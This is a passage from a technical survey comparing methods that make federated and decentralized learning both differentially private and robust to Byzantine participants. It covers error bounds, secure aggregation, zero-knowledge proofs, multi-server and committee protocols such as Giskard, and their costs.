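for n participants with m records each, f of them adversarial, and a model with d parameters. G² measures how much the honest participants' data differ. The term next to it, 1/(ε²m²), is roughly the variance of the noise that a participant must add to hide one record in an average over m records. In effect, privacy noise counts as an additional difference between honest participants, as in the five-agent example. It also falls with the square of m, so doubling every participant's data cuts it to a quarter.

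Requiring both privacy and robustness can add little error beyond what each adds alone. This extra error, the joint term, is f/d times the error from privacy alone. With f = 10 adversaries and d = 7,840 parameters, that is about 0.1%. This requires a suitable robust rule. For the median of each parameter or the geometric median, the known upper bound on the joint term is d times larger, which in this example is ten times the error from privacy alone.

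Allouah and colleagues' own rule, smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), avoids the extra factor. It measures how much each possible group of n − f gradients varies in its most variable direction, then averages the group for which this variation is smallest. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions, so it can be large in total but small in any one of them. To shift the average, attackers have to push in a common direction, where their effect is easier to detect. The rule is slow in this form because 100 participants, 10 of them adversaries, give about 17 trillion possible groups.

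With SMEA, Allouah and colleagues match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors for smooth, strongly convex losses. That bound holds only under very strict privacy. With 12 participants and 6,000 records each, it applies for ε below about 0.017, a hundredth of the smallest ε in Ye and colleagues' tests. At more common values of ε, the bound doesn't rule out a better method.

Allouah and colleagues also assume bounded gradients, which even the squared loss violates. Islamov and colleagues remove this assumption by clipping something else. In Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, each participant keeps a running estimate of its own gradient and proceeds as follows:

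1. It averages its recent gradients to reduce the randomness from sampling.
2. It subtracts its running estimate from this average and clips the difference.
3. It adds noise to the clipped difference and sends it to the server.
4. It moves its running estimate a little way along the clipped difference.

The server updates its own copy of each participant's estimate in the same way and aggregates these copies with a robust rule. As the estimates improve, the differences get smaller, so clipping distorts them less. The small updates also keep noise from building up too quickly in the server's copies.

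The resulting error depends on the sum

√d/(ε√h) + √(c·b) · √d/ε + √(c·b)

where h is the number of honest participants, b is the Byzantine share and c is a constant that depends on the robust rule. The middle term is again the extra cost of requiring both properties. Islamov and colleagues call their analysis essentially tight because the sum resembles Allouah and colleagues' lower bound. However, their joint term grows with the size of the model, and the joint term in the lower bound does not. With 20 honest and 5 Byzantine participants and c = 1, it is twice the cost of privacy for a model of any size. The likely reason is that their theorem covers every rule that meets the usual definition of robustness, which measures the total spread of the honest messages and not their spread in the worst direction.

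They tested the method on MNIST with 20 honest participants and values of ε from 3 to 23. When attackers sent the honest average multiplied by −10, the method was at least as accurate as Allouah and colleagues' algorithm.

### Adding noise after the screening

A trusted server can screen the exact updates first and add noise only once, to the result. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, analysed this arrangement. Their guarantee hides a participant's whole dataset from the other participants and from anyone who sees the models, but not from the server. They proved that the error, measured by the squared length of the gradient, is at least of the order of

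(f/n) · G² + (1 + f/n) · d·G² · log(1/δ)/(ε²(n − f)²)

Fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine, so the factor 1 + f/n is always below 1.5. Losing the Byzantine participants' data matters more, because it replaces n² with (n − f)², which can raise the privacy term up to fourfold. Neither effect depends on the size of the model.

The server still has to choose its robust rule carefully, because its noise must cover the largest change that one honest participant can cause in the result, and that change differs greatly between rules. Suppose 500 participants send 0, another 500 send 1, and the last one can send either. The last participant decides whether the median is 0 or 1, but can move the average by only 1/1001. Enough noise to hide that participant's effect on the median would make the median useless. The trimmed mean behaves more like the average. According to Xiang and colleagues'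 formula, it needs about 2.2 times as much noise as the average when there are 1,000 participants and a quarter of them are Byzantine.

Their algorithm reduces the noise further by mixing every incoming update with the previous round's noisy result before applying the robust aggregation rule. The previous result is already private, so only the new part needs protection. Without this step, their error bound for non-convex losses grows with the number of rounds.

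Xiang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 1,000 participants, 250 of them Byzantine. Each participant held images from only two classes. Of the robust rules they tried, only the trimmed mean and a form of clipping reached a useful accuracy with privacy noise, and the trimmed mean did best. In Ye and colleagues' tests, by contrast, both the trimmed mean and self-centred clipping failed under the strongest attacks once noise was added. The two studies used different attacks and networks, and they also had different requirements for the rule. Ye and colleagues needed it to cope with noisy inputs, while Xiang and colleagues needed its output to change little when one honest input changes.

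### Performance on new data

Most of these bounds concern how well a model fits the participants' data. A model that fits those data well can still do badly on new data, and noise often narrows this gap by making the model depend less on any single record. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) asked whether this benefit remains when some participants are Byzantine. They studied Allouah and colleagues' algorithm without momentum, in federated learning with a curious server.

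Their answer depends on the amount of noise. They measure how much the trained model's loss can change if one record in the training data is replaced, since a large change means that the model may do much worse on new data. For convex losses, this change is at most of the order of

γC²T · [1/((n − f)m) + √κ + √κ · (σ/C) · √(1 + d/(n − f))]

where T is the number of steps, γ their size, C the greatest length of a gradient and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The last term grows with σ, so up to a point more noise makes the guarantee worse.

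The proof uses an attack based on membership inference. Byzantine participants check the messages for signs of a particular record and change their behaviour if they find any, so the final model depends heavily on whether that record was present. More noise lets them shift the model further without their messages looking unusual, as long as they can still detect the record. For convex losses and SMEA, Boudou and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same kind, so the increase is not just a result of a loose upper bound.

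Once the noise is strong enough to hide the record, the attackers can no longer tell when to act. The ordinary privacy guarantee then limits the change to the largest possible loss multiplied by e^ε − 1 + δ. This bound is about 11% of the largest possible loss at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 1 it exceeds the largest possible loss and so no longer restricts the change.

Very strong noise does not resolve the conflict. A model trained on almost pure noise does equally badly on training data and new data, so the gap is small but the model is useless. The result also implies that Byzantine attackers get some of their power from private information, and that protecting this information can take that power away. This benefit cannot appear in a threat model that assumes the attackers are omniscient.

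### Why robustness and privacy can also help each other

Statisticians, however, have found that privacy and robustness are mutually beneficial when a trusted party holds the data. Allouah and colleagues cite 2022 results by Georgiev and Hopkins, and by Hopkins and colleagues.

Privacy brings some robustness because it limits how much each record can affect the outcome. If δ is 0, replacing one record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, so replacing k records can make it at most e^(kε) times as likely. Suppose an algorithm with ε = 0.5 gives a bad estimate once in a million runs on honest data. If an attacker replaces ten records, the probability of a bad estimate is at most e⁵ in a million, or about 0.00015.

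Robustness can also be turned into privacy. Suppose a hospital wants to publish the median age of 1,001 patients without revealing anyone's age:

1. For every possible answer, it counts how many records it would have to change to make that answer the median.
2. It gives each answer a weight of e^(−ε·count/2).
3. It picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to the weights.

Replacing one patient changes every count by at most one, so no answer becomes more than e^ε times as likely, which makes the procedure private. It is also accurate if many patients have ages near the median. With ε = 1, an answer that would take 40 changes has two billionths of the true median's weight. A robust estimate is useful here because an attacker, or the hospital itself, would have to change many records to move it far.

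These results don't contradict the tradeoff in decentralized learning, because the hospital sees every exact record and randomises only the final answer. An agent in Ye and colleagues' network has to look for false models among messages from its neighbours that are already noisy.

The attackers also differ: in the statistical results, they replace a limited number of records, and the guarantee weakens with each one. A single Byzantine agent in Ye and colleagues' smaller test represents 6,000 records. With ε = 4.72, changing that many records could multiply the probability of a bad result by e^28,320, so the privacy guarantee gives no useful protection against such an agent. The agent can also ignore the clipping and noise that the protocol requires and send a model that no dataset would have produced.

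Many of the statistical results also assume that all honest data come from the same distribution. Agents with very different data make the problem harder even for a trusted server, which is why Xiang and colleagues still find a penalty for requiring both privacy and robustness.

Even without a trusted party, the conflict between privacy and robustness can disappear if the attackers are weak enough. Allouah and colleagues cite work from 2022 on a simpler task, in which each participant answers only one query. It found that local privacy and robustness do not interfere if the adversaries can corrupt their data only before the noise is added. A hospital with mislabelled scans but working software meets this condition, since it still clips its gradients and adds its noise correctly. The result does not cover an intruder who controls a hospital's software and can change what it sends after the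 noise is added.

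## Can hidden messages still be screened for malicious content?

Agents can hide their exact models and reveal only a combination of them, instead of adding noise to the models. Secure aggregation, for example, reveals only the sum. This sum is as accurate as an ordinary one, but the method hides false models just as well as honest ones.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose A, B and E want to reveal the sum of their models, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.05, and nothing else. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one agent adds to its model and the other subtracts. If the masks are 7 for A and B, −4 for A and E, and 12 for B and E, the agents send these messages:

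| Agent | Calculation | Message |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 + 7 − 4 | 4.0 |
| B | 1.1 − 7 + 12 | 6.1 |
| E | 1.05 + 4 − 12 | −6.95 |

The messages add up to 3.15, which is the sum of the models. Actual protocols use whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked message is equally likely to be any number, whatever the model is. In federated learning the server receives the messages, but without a server each agent can receive those of its own neighbours.

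If E enters 100 instead of 1.05, it sends 92. An honest agent could have sent 92 just as easily as 4.0 or 6.1, so no one can tell from the messages which agent lied.

### Proofs about a hidden input

A zero-knowledge proof lets an agent show that its hidden model meets some condition without revealing the model. The agent first has to fix the model with a commitment. A common kind, the Pedersen commitment, turns a number w into

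C(w, r) = g^w · h^r

where g and h are public elements of a large mathematical group and r is a random number that hides w. To pass off a different number as w later, the agent would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem, for which nobody knows an efficient method on ordinary computers. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two numbers, so others can check additions without seeing what went into them.

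In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), participants scale their updates to a standard length, then commit to every parameter and to the original length. In the basic design, the party that combines the updates checks that each one has the standard length, which works only if that party isn't colluding with a cheating participant. An extension replaces this check with a proof that no parameter exceeds a limit and that the length is approximately correct.

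Such a proof excludes a value of 100 but not a false value within the allowed range. If all five agents must prove that their models lie between 0 and 2, E can still submit 2 and move the average from 1.05 to 1.24, and it can repeat this every round. Flipping an update's sign does not change its length, so the flipped update passes any length limit that the original met. Participants could instead prove that they carried out a training step correctly, which *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) lists as another use of such proofs. That takes more computation, and a hospital with mislabelled scans would still pass.

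Proofs about inputs can also complicate the privacy argument. *Armadillo* (2025) points out that two earlier systems with input checks, RoFL and ACORN-detect, claimed privacy against a malicious server without a formal proof. The usual simulation argument fails for them unless the simulator can publish a commitment and later open it to a number of its choice.

### Two servers that do not collude

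To remove outliers, somebody has to compare the updates. In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, two servers do this together. Each participant splits its update into two random-looking shares that add up to the update, and sends one to each server. For example, A might split 1.0 into 7.3 and −6.3, and E might split 100 into 40 and 60. The servers then proceed as follows:

1. Each server subtracts A's share from E's. The results are 32.7 and 66.3, which are shares of the difference, 99.
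2. The servers turn these into the squared distance, using random numbers prepared in advance.
3. One server learns the distances between all pairs of updates and runs a rule such as Krum on them. This gives each update a weight.
4. It splits the weights into shares as well, and the servers jointly compute the weighted sum, which only the other server sees before publication.

Step 2 is harder than step 1 because neither server can square its share alone. If d is the difference and the servers hold shares of a random number a and of its square, they can safely reveal d − a, because a hides d. They then use the identity

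d² = (d − a)² + 2(d − a)·a + a²

in which every term is either public or a public multiple of something they hold in shares. The result is exactly what the robust rule would have given on visible updates, and participants upload at most about twice as much as usual.

The distances leak some information. If the server that sees them colludes with E, whose honest model is 1.05, A's distance of 0.05 from E reveals that A's model is either 1.0 or 1.1. If C also colludes, its model of 0.9 and A's distance of 0.1 from it show that A's model is 1.0. With millions of parameters, a few colluders would learn far less, and the paper considers the leak marginal. The paper is less clear about whether such collusion can happen. Its security model allows the servers to collude with malicious participants, but a later passage assumes that the servers have no incentive to, perhaps because of a large penalty.

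The servers also have to do a lot of computation. In Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, a private version of a rule called FLAME took 14,840 seconds, or about four hours, for one round with 32 participants and the image-recognition network ResNet-18. Most of that time goes to computing distances between updates, so Zhang and colleagues compute them on compressed updates. Both servers multiply their shares by the same public random matrix, which they can do without communicating, and then compare the results, which have far fewer entries. The distances are only approximate and some malicious updates may get through, so the servers also limit the magnitude of the updates they keep.

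A single server can work without a partner by computing on encrypted updates. Choffrut, Sirdey and Guerraoui (2023) implemented a trimmed mean this way in *SABLE* and report practical running times.

### Comparing models without a server

In Brave, the protocol by Xu and colleagues, the agents do the comparing themselves. Some agents may be honest-but-curious, some Byzantine, and some both, but none can intercept messages between others. A round has four stages:

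1. Every agent publishes a commitment to its model, so it cannot change the model later.
2. Every pair of agents exchanges masked models. Each of the two adds its own mask to the masked model it received and sends the result to everyone outside the pair. Both models now carry the same two masks.
3. The other agents compare the results. In this way they sort all the models, parameter by parameter, and drop the f largest and f smallest values.
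4. The agents add up the remaining values with secure aggregation and check the total against the commitments.

Comparing two numbers that carry the same masks shows which is larger, but it also shows by how much. If the masks of A and B add up to 7, C receives 8.0 and 8.1, so it knows that B's model is exactly 0.1 above A's. In the same way it learns that D's is 0.2 above A's and E's is 0.05 above. Suppose that all five agents are honest and drop the highest and lowest values. They publish 1.05, the average of A, B and E. That average must be 0.05 above A's model, so C can work out that A holds 1.0, and then it has everyone else's model too. (Brave would need a sixth agent to tolerate a liar, but the arithmetic would be the same.)

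This follows from Xu and colleagues' equations for the comparison. Their privacy definition doesn't rule it out, because the definition considers only what an observer learns from the victim's own messages, while C combines messages from both members of a pair with the published result.

*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) assumes that malicious agents may attack privacy and correctness at the same time. In each round, the agents randomly choose a committee large enough that a majority of its members are almost certainly honest. Every agent splits its input into secret shares for the committee, which runs a robust rule on the shares and reveals only the result.

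Running a whole robust rule on shares would be slow, so each agent does part of the calculation before sharing anything. The committee only has to check that some update could have produced the result, not that the agent calculated it correctly, because a robust rule can tolerate any update. In RSA, one of the adapted rules, an agent reports for each parameter only whether its own model is above or below the global one. Any combination of answers is possible, so the committee only checks that each answer is one of the two permitted values.

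With RSA, the committee's calculation took about 46 seconds of processor time per round for 1,000 agents and 100,000 parameters. A version of clipping took about 30 times as long per round, but it needed so many fewer rounds that it learned faster overall and reached a higher accuracy. To make clipping easy to check, Franzese and colleagues limit each parameter separately rather than the length of the whole update. The existing proof of robustness does not cover this change, so they rely on experiments. They add no noise to the result, so, as they note, the trained model can still leak private data.

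### What a hidden sum still reveals

Even with perfect encryption, the sum of the models is visible, so if all the other contributors collude, they can subtract their own models from it and recover the victim's.

In sparse networks, a coalition can recover the hidden weights and models without including everyone else, by using the lattice attack from *When Topology Betrays Privacy*. The attack needs at least as many independent sums as there are hidden models to separate. In a complete graph with equal weights, every colluder receives the same sum, so the attack fails no matter how many collude.

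The tests used large coalitions. In small random networks with ten agents and 20 links, six of them colluding, the attackers' list of possible weights included all the true ones in 98 of 100 trials, but the list had about 1,500 entries on average. Attackers who knew which agents were neighbours could discard many false combinations, though some of the remaining false ones still produced recognisable images. With 20 agents, 14 of them colluding, the success rate was 72%. Even in a successful attack, the attackers may recover an update without knowing whose it is. In undirected networks, coalitions could not reach most honest agents until they approached half of the network, although in a very sparse network a few colluders may be enough to isolate an agent.

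Adding noise to agents' models before secure aggregation doesn't prevent the attack, because the colluders can separate the noisy models just as they would the exact ones. The noise still protects the data as much as it would without encryption, but secure aggregation adds no further protection. Adding noise to each sum did prevent full reconstruction. A noise-tolerant version of the attack still found between a quarter and half of the true weight vectors, too few to complete the attack. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* describes this result as preliminary.

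An agent that receives a sum cannot be trusted to add this noise, since it would know the noise and could subtract it. The agents have to use distributed noise, which they generate jointly so that nobody knows the total, and add it before anyone sees the result.

### Finding a median by counting

Giskard (Touat et al., 2026) combines distributed noise with a robust rule, the median of each parameter. Finding a median normally means sorting the values, which is slow with secret shares. In Giskard, each agent instead repeatedly checks whether its value is at most a public number p. Agents can do this alone, so the protocol only has to add up their answers in secret.

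Suppose that A to D hold their usual models, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, and E is Byzantine and always answers no. All values must lie between −2 and 2, so the search starts in the middle. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. If at least three of the five answer yes, the search continues below p, and otherwise above it:

| p | Yes from A to D | Yes from E | Total | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
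| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 to 1.25 |
| 1.125 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 to 1.125 |
| 1.0625 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.0625 to 1.125 |

The middle of the remaining range is 1.094, and further questions would bring it closer to 1.1. If E always answered yes, the search would approach 1.0. E can also answer inconsistently, for example by claiming that its value is below 1 but above 1.5, but this cannot move the result outside the interval from 1.0 to 1.1.

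E could do much more damage by answering 5, which would count as five agents. To prevent this, the agents that receive the shares of an answer b compute b·(1 − b) on the shares and reveal the product. The product is zero only if b is 0 or 1. For b = 5 it is −20, so they replace E's answer with 0. An honest agent's product is always zero, so it doesn't reveal which answer the agent gave. Each Byzantine agent can therefore change a count by at most one.

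This is enough to prove robustness. Without privacy noise, the result differs from the honest mean by at most

√((n − f)/(⌈n/2⌉ − f)) · σ

plus half the width of the last range, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest values, f is the number of Byzantine agents and ⌈n/2⌉ is half the number of agents, rounded up. With 24 Byzantine agents out of 100, the first part is about 1.7 standard deviations.

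### A tree of committees

If one committee collected every answer, its members' work would grow with the size of the network. Touat and colleagues spread the work over a tree of small committees:

1. Each agent splits its answers into shares for one of the committees at the bottom of the tree.
2. That committee checks that each answer is 0 or 1 and adds up the valid ones, still as shares.
3. Its members split their shares of the count again for the committee above, which combines the counts from several committees. This continues up to the root.
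4. The root committee adds noise to the total, reveals the noisy count, chooses the next p and sends it back down the tree.

The agents choose the committees at random before training and keep them throughout. The protocol requires that fewer than a quarter of each committee's members be corrupted, partly because of how it multiplies shares. Within this limit, corrupted members cannot read the hidden answers, falsify a count, or stop the protocol by withholding or altering shares.

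The corrupted share of the whole network must therefore also stay somewhat below a quarter, because a random committee may have a larger corrupted share than the network does. The closer the network is to the limit, the larger the committees have to be. The adversary must also choose which agents to corrupt before the committees are formed. If it could wait, it could break the guarantee by corrupting only a quarter of the root committee, which might be under a hundred agents in a network of a million.

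### The privacy budget of a large model

No single member of the root committee may choose the noise, so every member draws a random whole number within fixed limits and shares it bit by bit. The committee checks these bits in the same way as the answers. The honest members' numbers alone are enough to guarantee privacy, so corrupted members gain nothing by leaving theirs out or subtracting them afterwards.

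Noise on a count can be small because one agent changes the count by at most one. The same noise also protects the agent's whole dataset, since all of its data affect only that one answer. For K counts, the noise variance and the privacy guarantee are

σ² = K/(2ρ) and ε = ρ + 2·√(ρ · log(1/δ))

apart from small corrections. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ρ is a privacy budget, unrelated to the contraction constant. Finding one median with ten counts at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ takes noise with a standard deviation of about 15.5. This would make the median of five agents meaningless but would hardly affect the median of a million.

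A model needs a separate median for every parameter in every round. The MNIST classifier with 7,840 parameters would need 7.84 million counts for a short 100-round training run. At ε = 1, the standard deviation of the noise in each count rises to about 13,700. That is 1.4% of a million agents, but more than the 11,850 agents in Touat and colleagues' accuracy tests. At ε = 10, it is about 1,590.

The noise also reduces the number of Byzantine agents that the guarantee covers, because an error in the count has the same effect as false answers. For the classifier at ε = 10, Touat and colleagues' theorem allows for an error of about 10,300 in the worst of the 7.84 million counts, with a 1% chance that the error is larger. The median can tolerate at most 5,924 false answers among 11,850 agents, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. The theorem also makes a deduction for corrupted members of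 the root committee, who can all choose the largest permitted number instead of a random one. These problems shrink as the network grows but get worse with larger models and longer training.

### Communication at a million agents

Touat and colleagues compare Giskard with two other ways to organise the same calculation, one in which every agent shares its answers with all the others and one with a single committee. They calculated the resources each needs from formulas based on working code, without running a network of a million computers. The figures are for one parameter, with ten counts, and for an agent that happens to have every role in the tree.

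With 10% Byzantine agents, this load grows about fivefold, from 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 agents to 1.99 terabytes in a network of a million. With a single committee, it grows about 572-fold. Giskard has its greatest advantage at a million agents with 1% Byzantine, where the load is 722 times lower than with a single committee. The whole network sends slightly more data under Giskard, but no agent handles as large a share of it.

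At one gigabit per second, an agent would still need more than four hours to transfer the 1.99 terabytes required for a single parameter. Transfer time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the small MNIST classifier would take almost four years per round. Most agents would have much less to do, but the round cannot finish without the root committee. Generating the noise accounts for 89.5% of the 1.99 terabytes, so a more efficient way to generate it would help most.

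### Accuracy under attack

Touat and colleagues tested accuracy separately, by simulating the protocol without encryption. In one set of tests, 25 of 100 agents were Byzantine, one more than the protocol permits, and there was no privacy noise. The attackers knew everything. These are the best accuracies that the models reached when the attackers sent a negative multiple of the honest average:

| Data | Giskard's median | Trimmed mean | CAF |
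|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, very different data | 18% | 47% | 97% |
| MNIST, moderately different data | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, moderately different data | 21% | 26% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, similar data | 57% | 48% | 70% |

CAF looks for directions in which the updates vary suspiciously. It is far more accurate than the median when agents' data differ, but it would be too slow on secret shares. With "very different" data, about half of the agents drew at least three-quarters of their images from one class. An organisation whose participants specialise to that extent would lose a lot of accuracy by using a rule like the median because it is easy to compute on secret shares.

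Adding privacy noise reverses the comparison. In the network of 11,850 agents, 24% of them Byzantine, the task was to recognise handwritten characters from EMNIST. Giskard was more accurate than local noise with either the median or CAF in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and privacy level. Under sign-flipping at ε = 10, its accuracy was about 91%, some 56 percentage points higher than that of the versions with local noise. In those versions, agents add noise to their models before the robust rule compares them, whereas Giskard's noise affects only the counts.

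The other figures are less impressive than they look. Under the attack in the table above, Giskard reached 63.1%, against 16.0% for local noise with CAF, but at ε = 100, which gives no meaningful protection. The share of corrupted agents was also so close to the limit of one quarter that the tree would not have worked. By a rough calculation, a random committee would need around 10,000 of the 11,850 agents to keep its corrupted share below a quarter with the failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ that Touat and colleagues use elsewhere. The test shows the benefit of adding noise after the comparison, but Giskard could not deliver that benefit efficiently at that level of corruption.

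### Costs and assumptions compared with local noise

| Method | Assumptions needed for privacy | What becomes visible | Protection against false models | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local noise with a robust rule | None about other agents | Every noisy model | Any robust rule, weakened by the noise | Accuracy |
| Secure aggregation alone | Enough honest agents in each sum | Exact sums | None | Modest extra communication |
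| Secure aggregation with input proofs | As above | Exact sums | A limit on the size of each lie | Computing and checking the proofs |
| Two servers, as in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* | The servers do not collude | Exact result; distances to one server | Rules based on distances | Up to hours of server time per round for large models |
| Brave, by Xu and colleagues | No interception of others' messages | Exact result and differences between models | Trimmed mean | A comparison for every pair of agents |
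| Committee, as in Franzese and colleagues | An honest majority in a random committee | Exact result | Rules with inputs that are easy to check | A committee whose work grows with the network |
| Giskard, by Touat and colleagues | Under a quarter corrupted, chosen in advance | Noisy counts and the resulting median | Median | Up to terabytes per parameter per round |

With local noise, agents need to communicate only with their neighbours, a practical advantage that the table leaves out. In Brave, every pair of agents exchanges messages, and the committees in the last two rows may include agents from anywhere in the network. Sensors that can reach only the nearest few devices would have to relay this traffic through each other.
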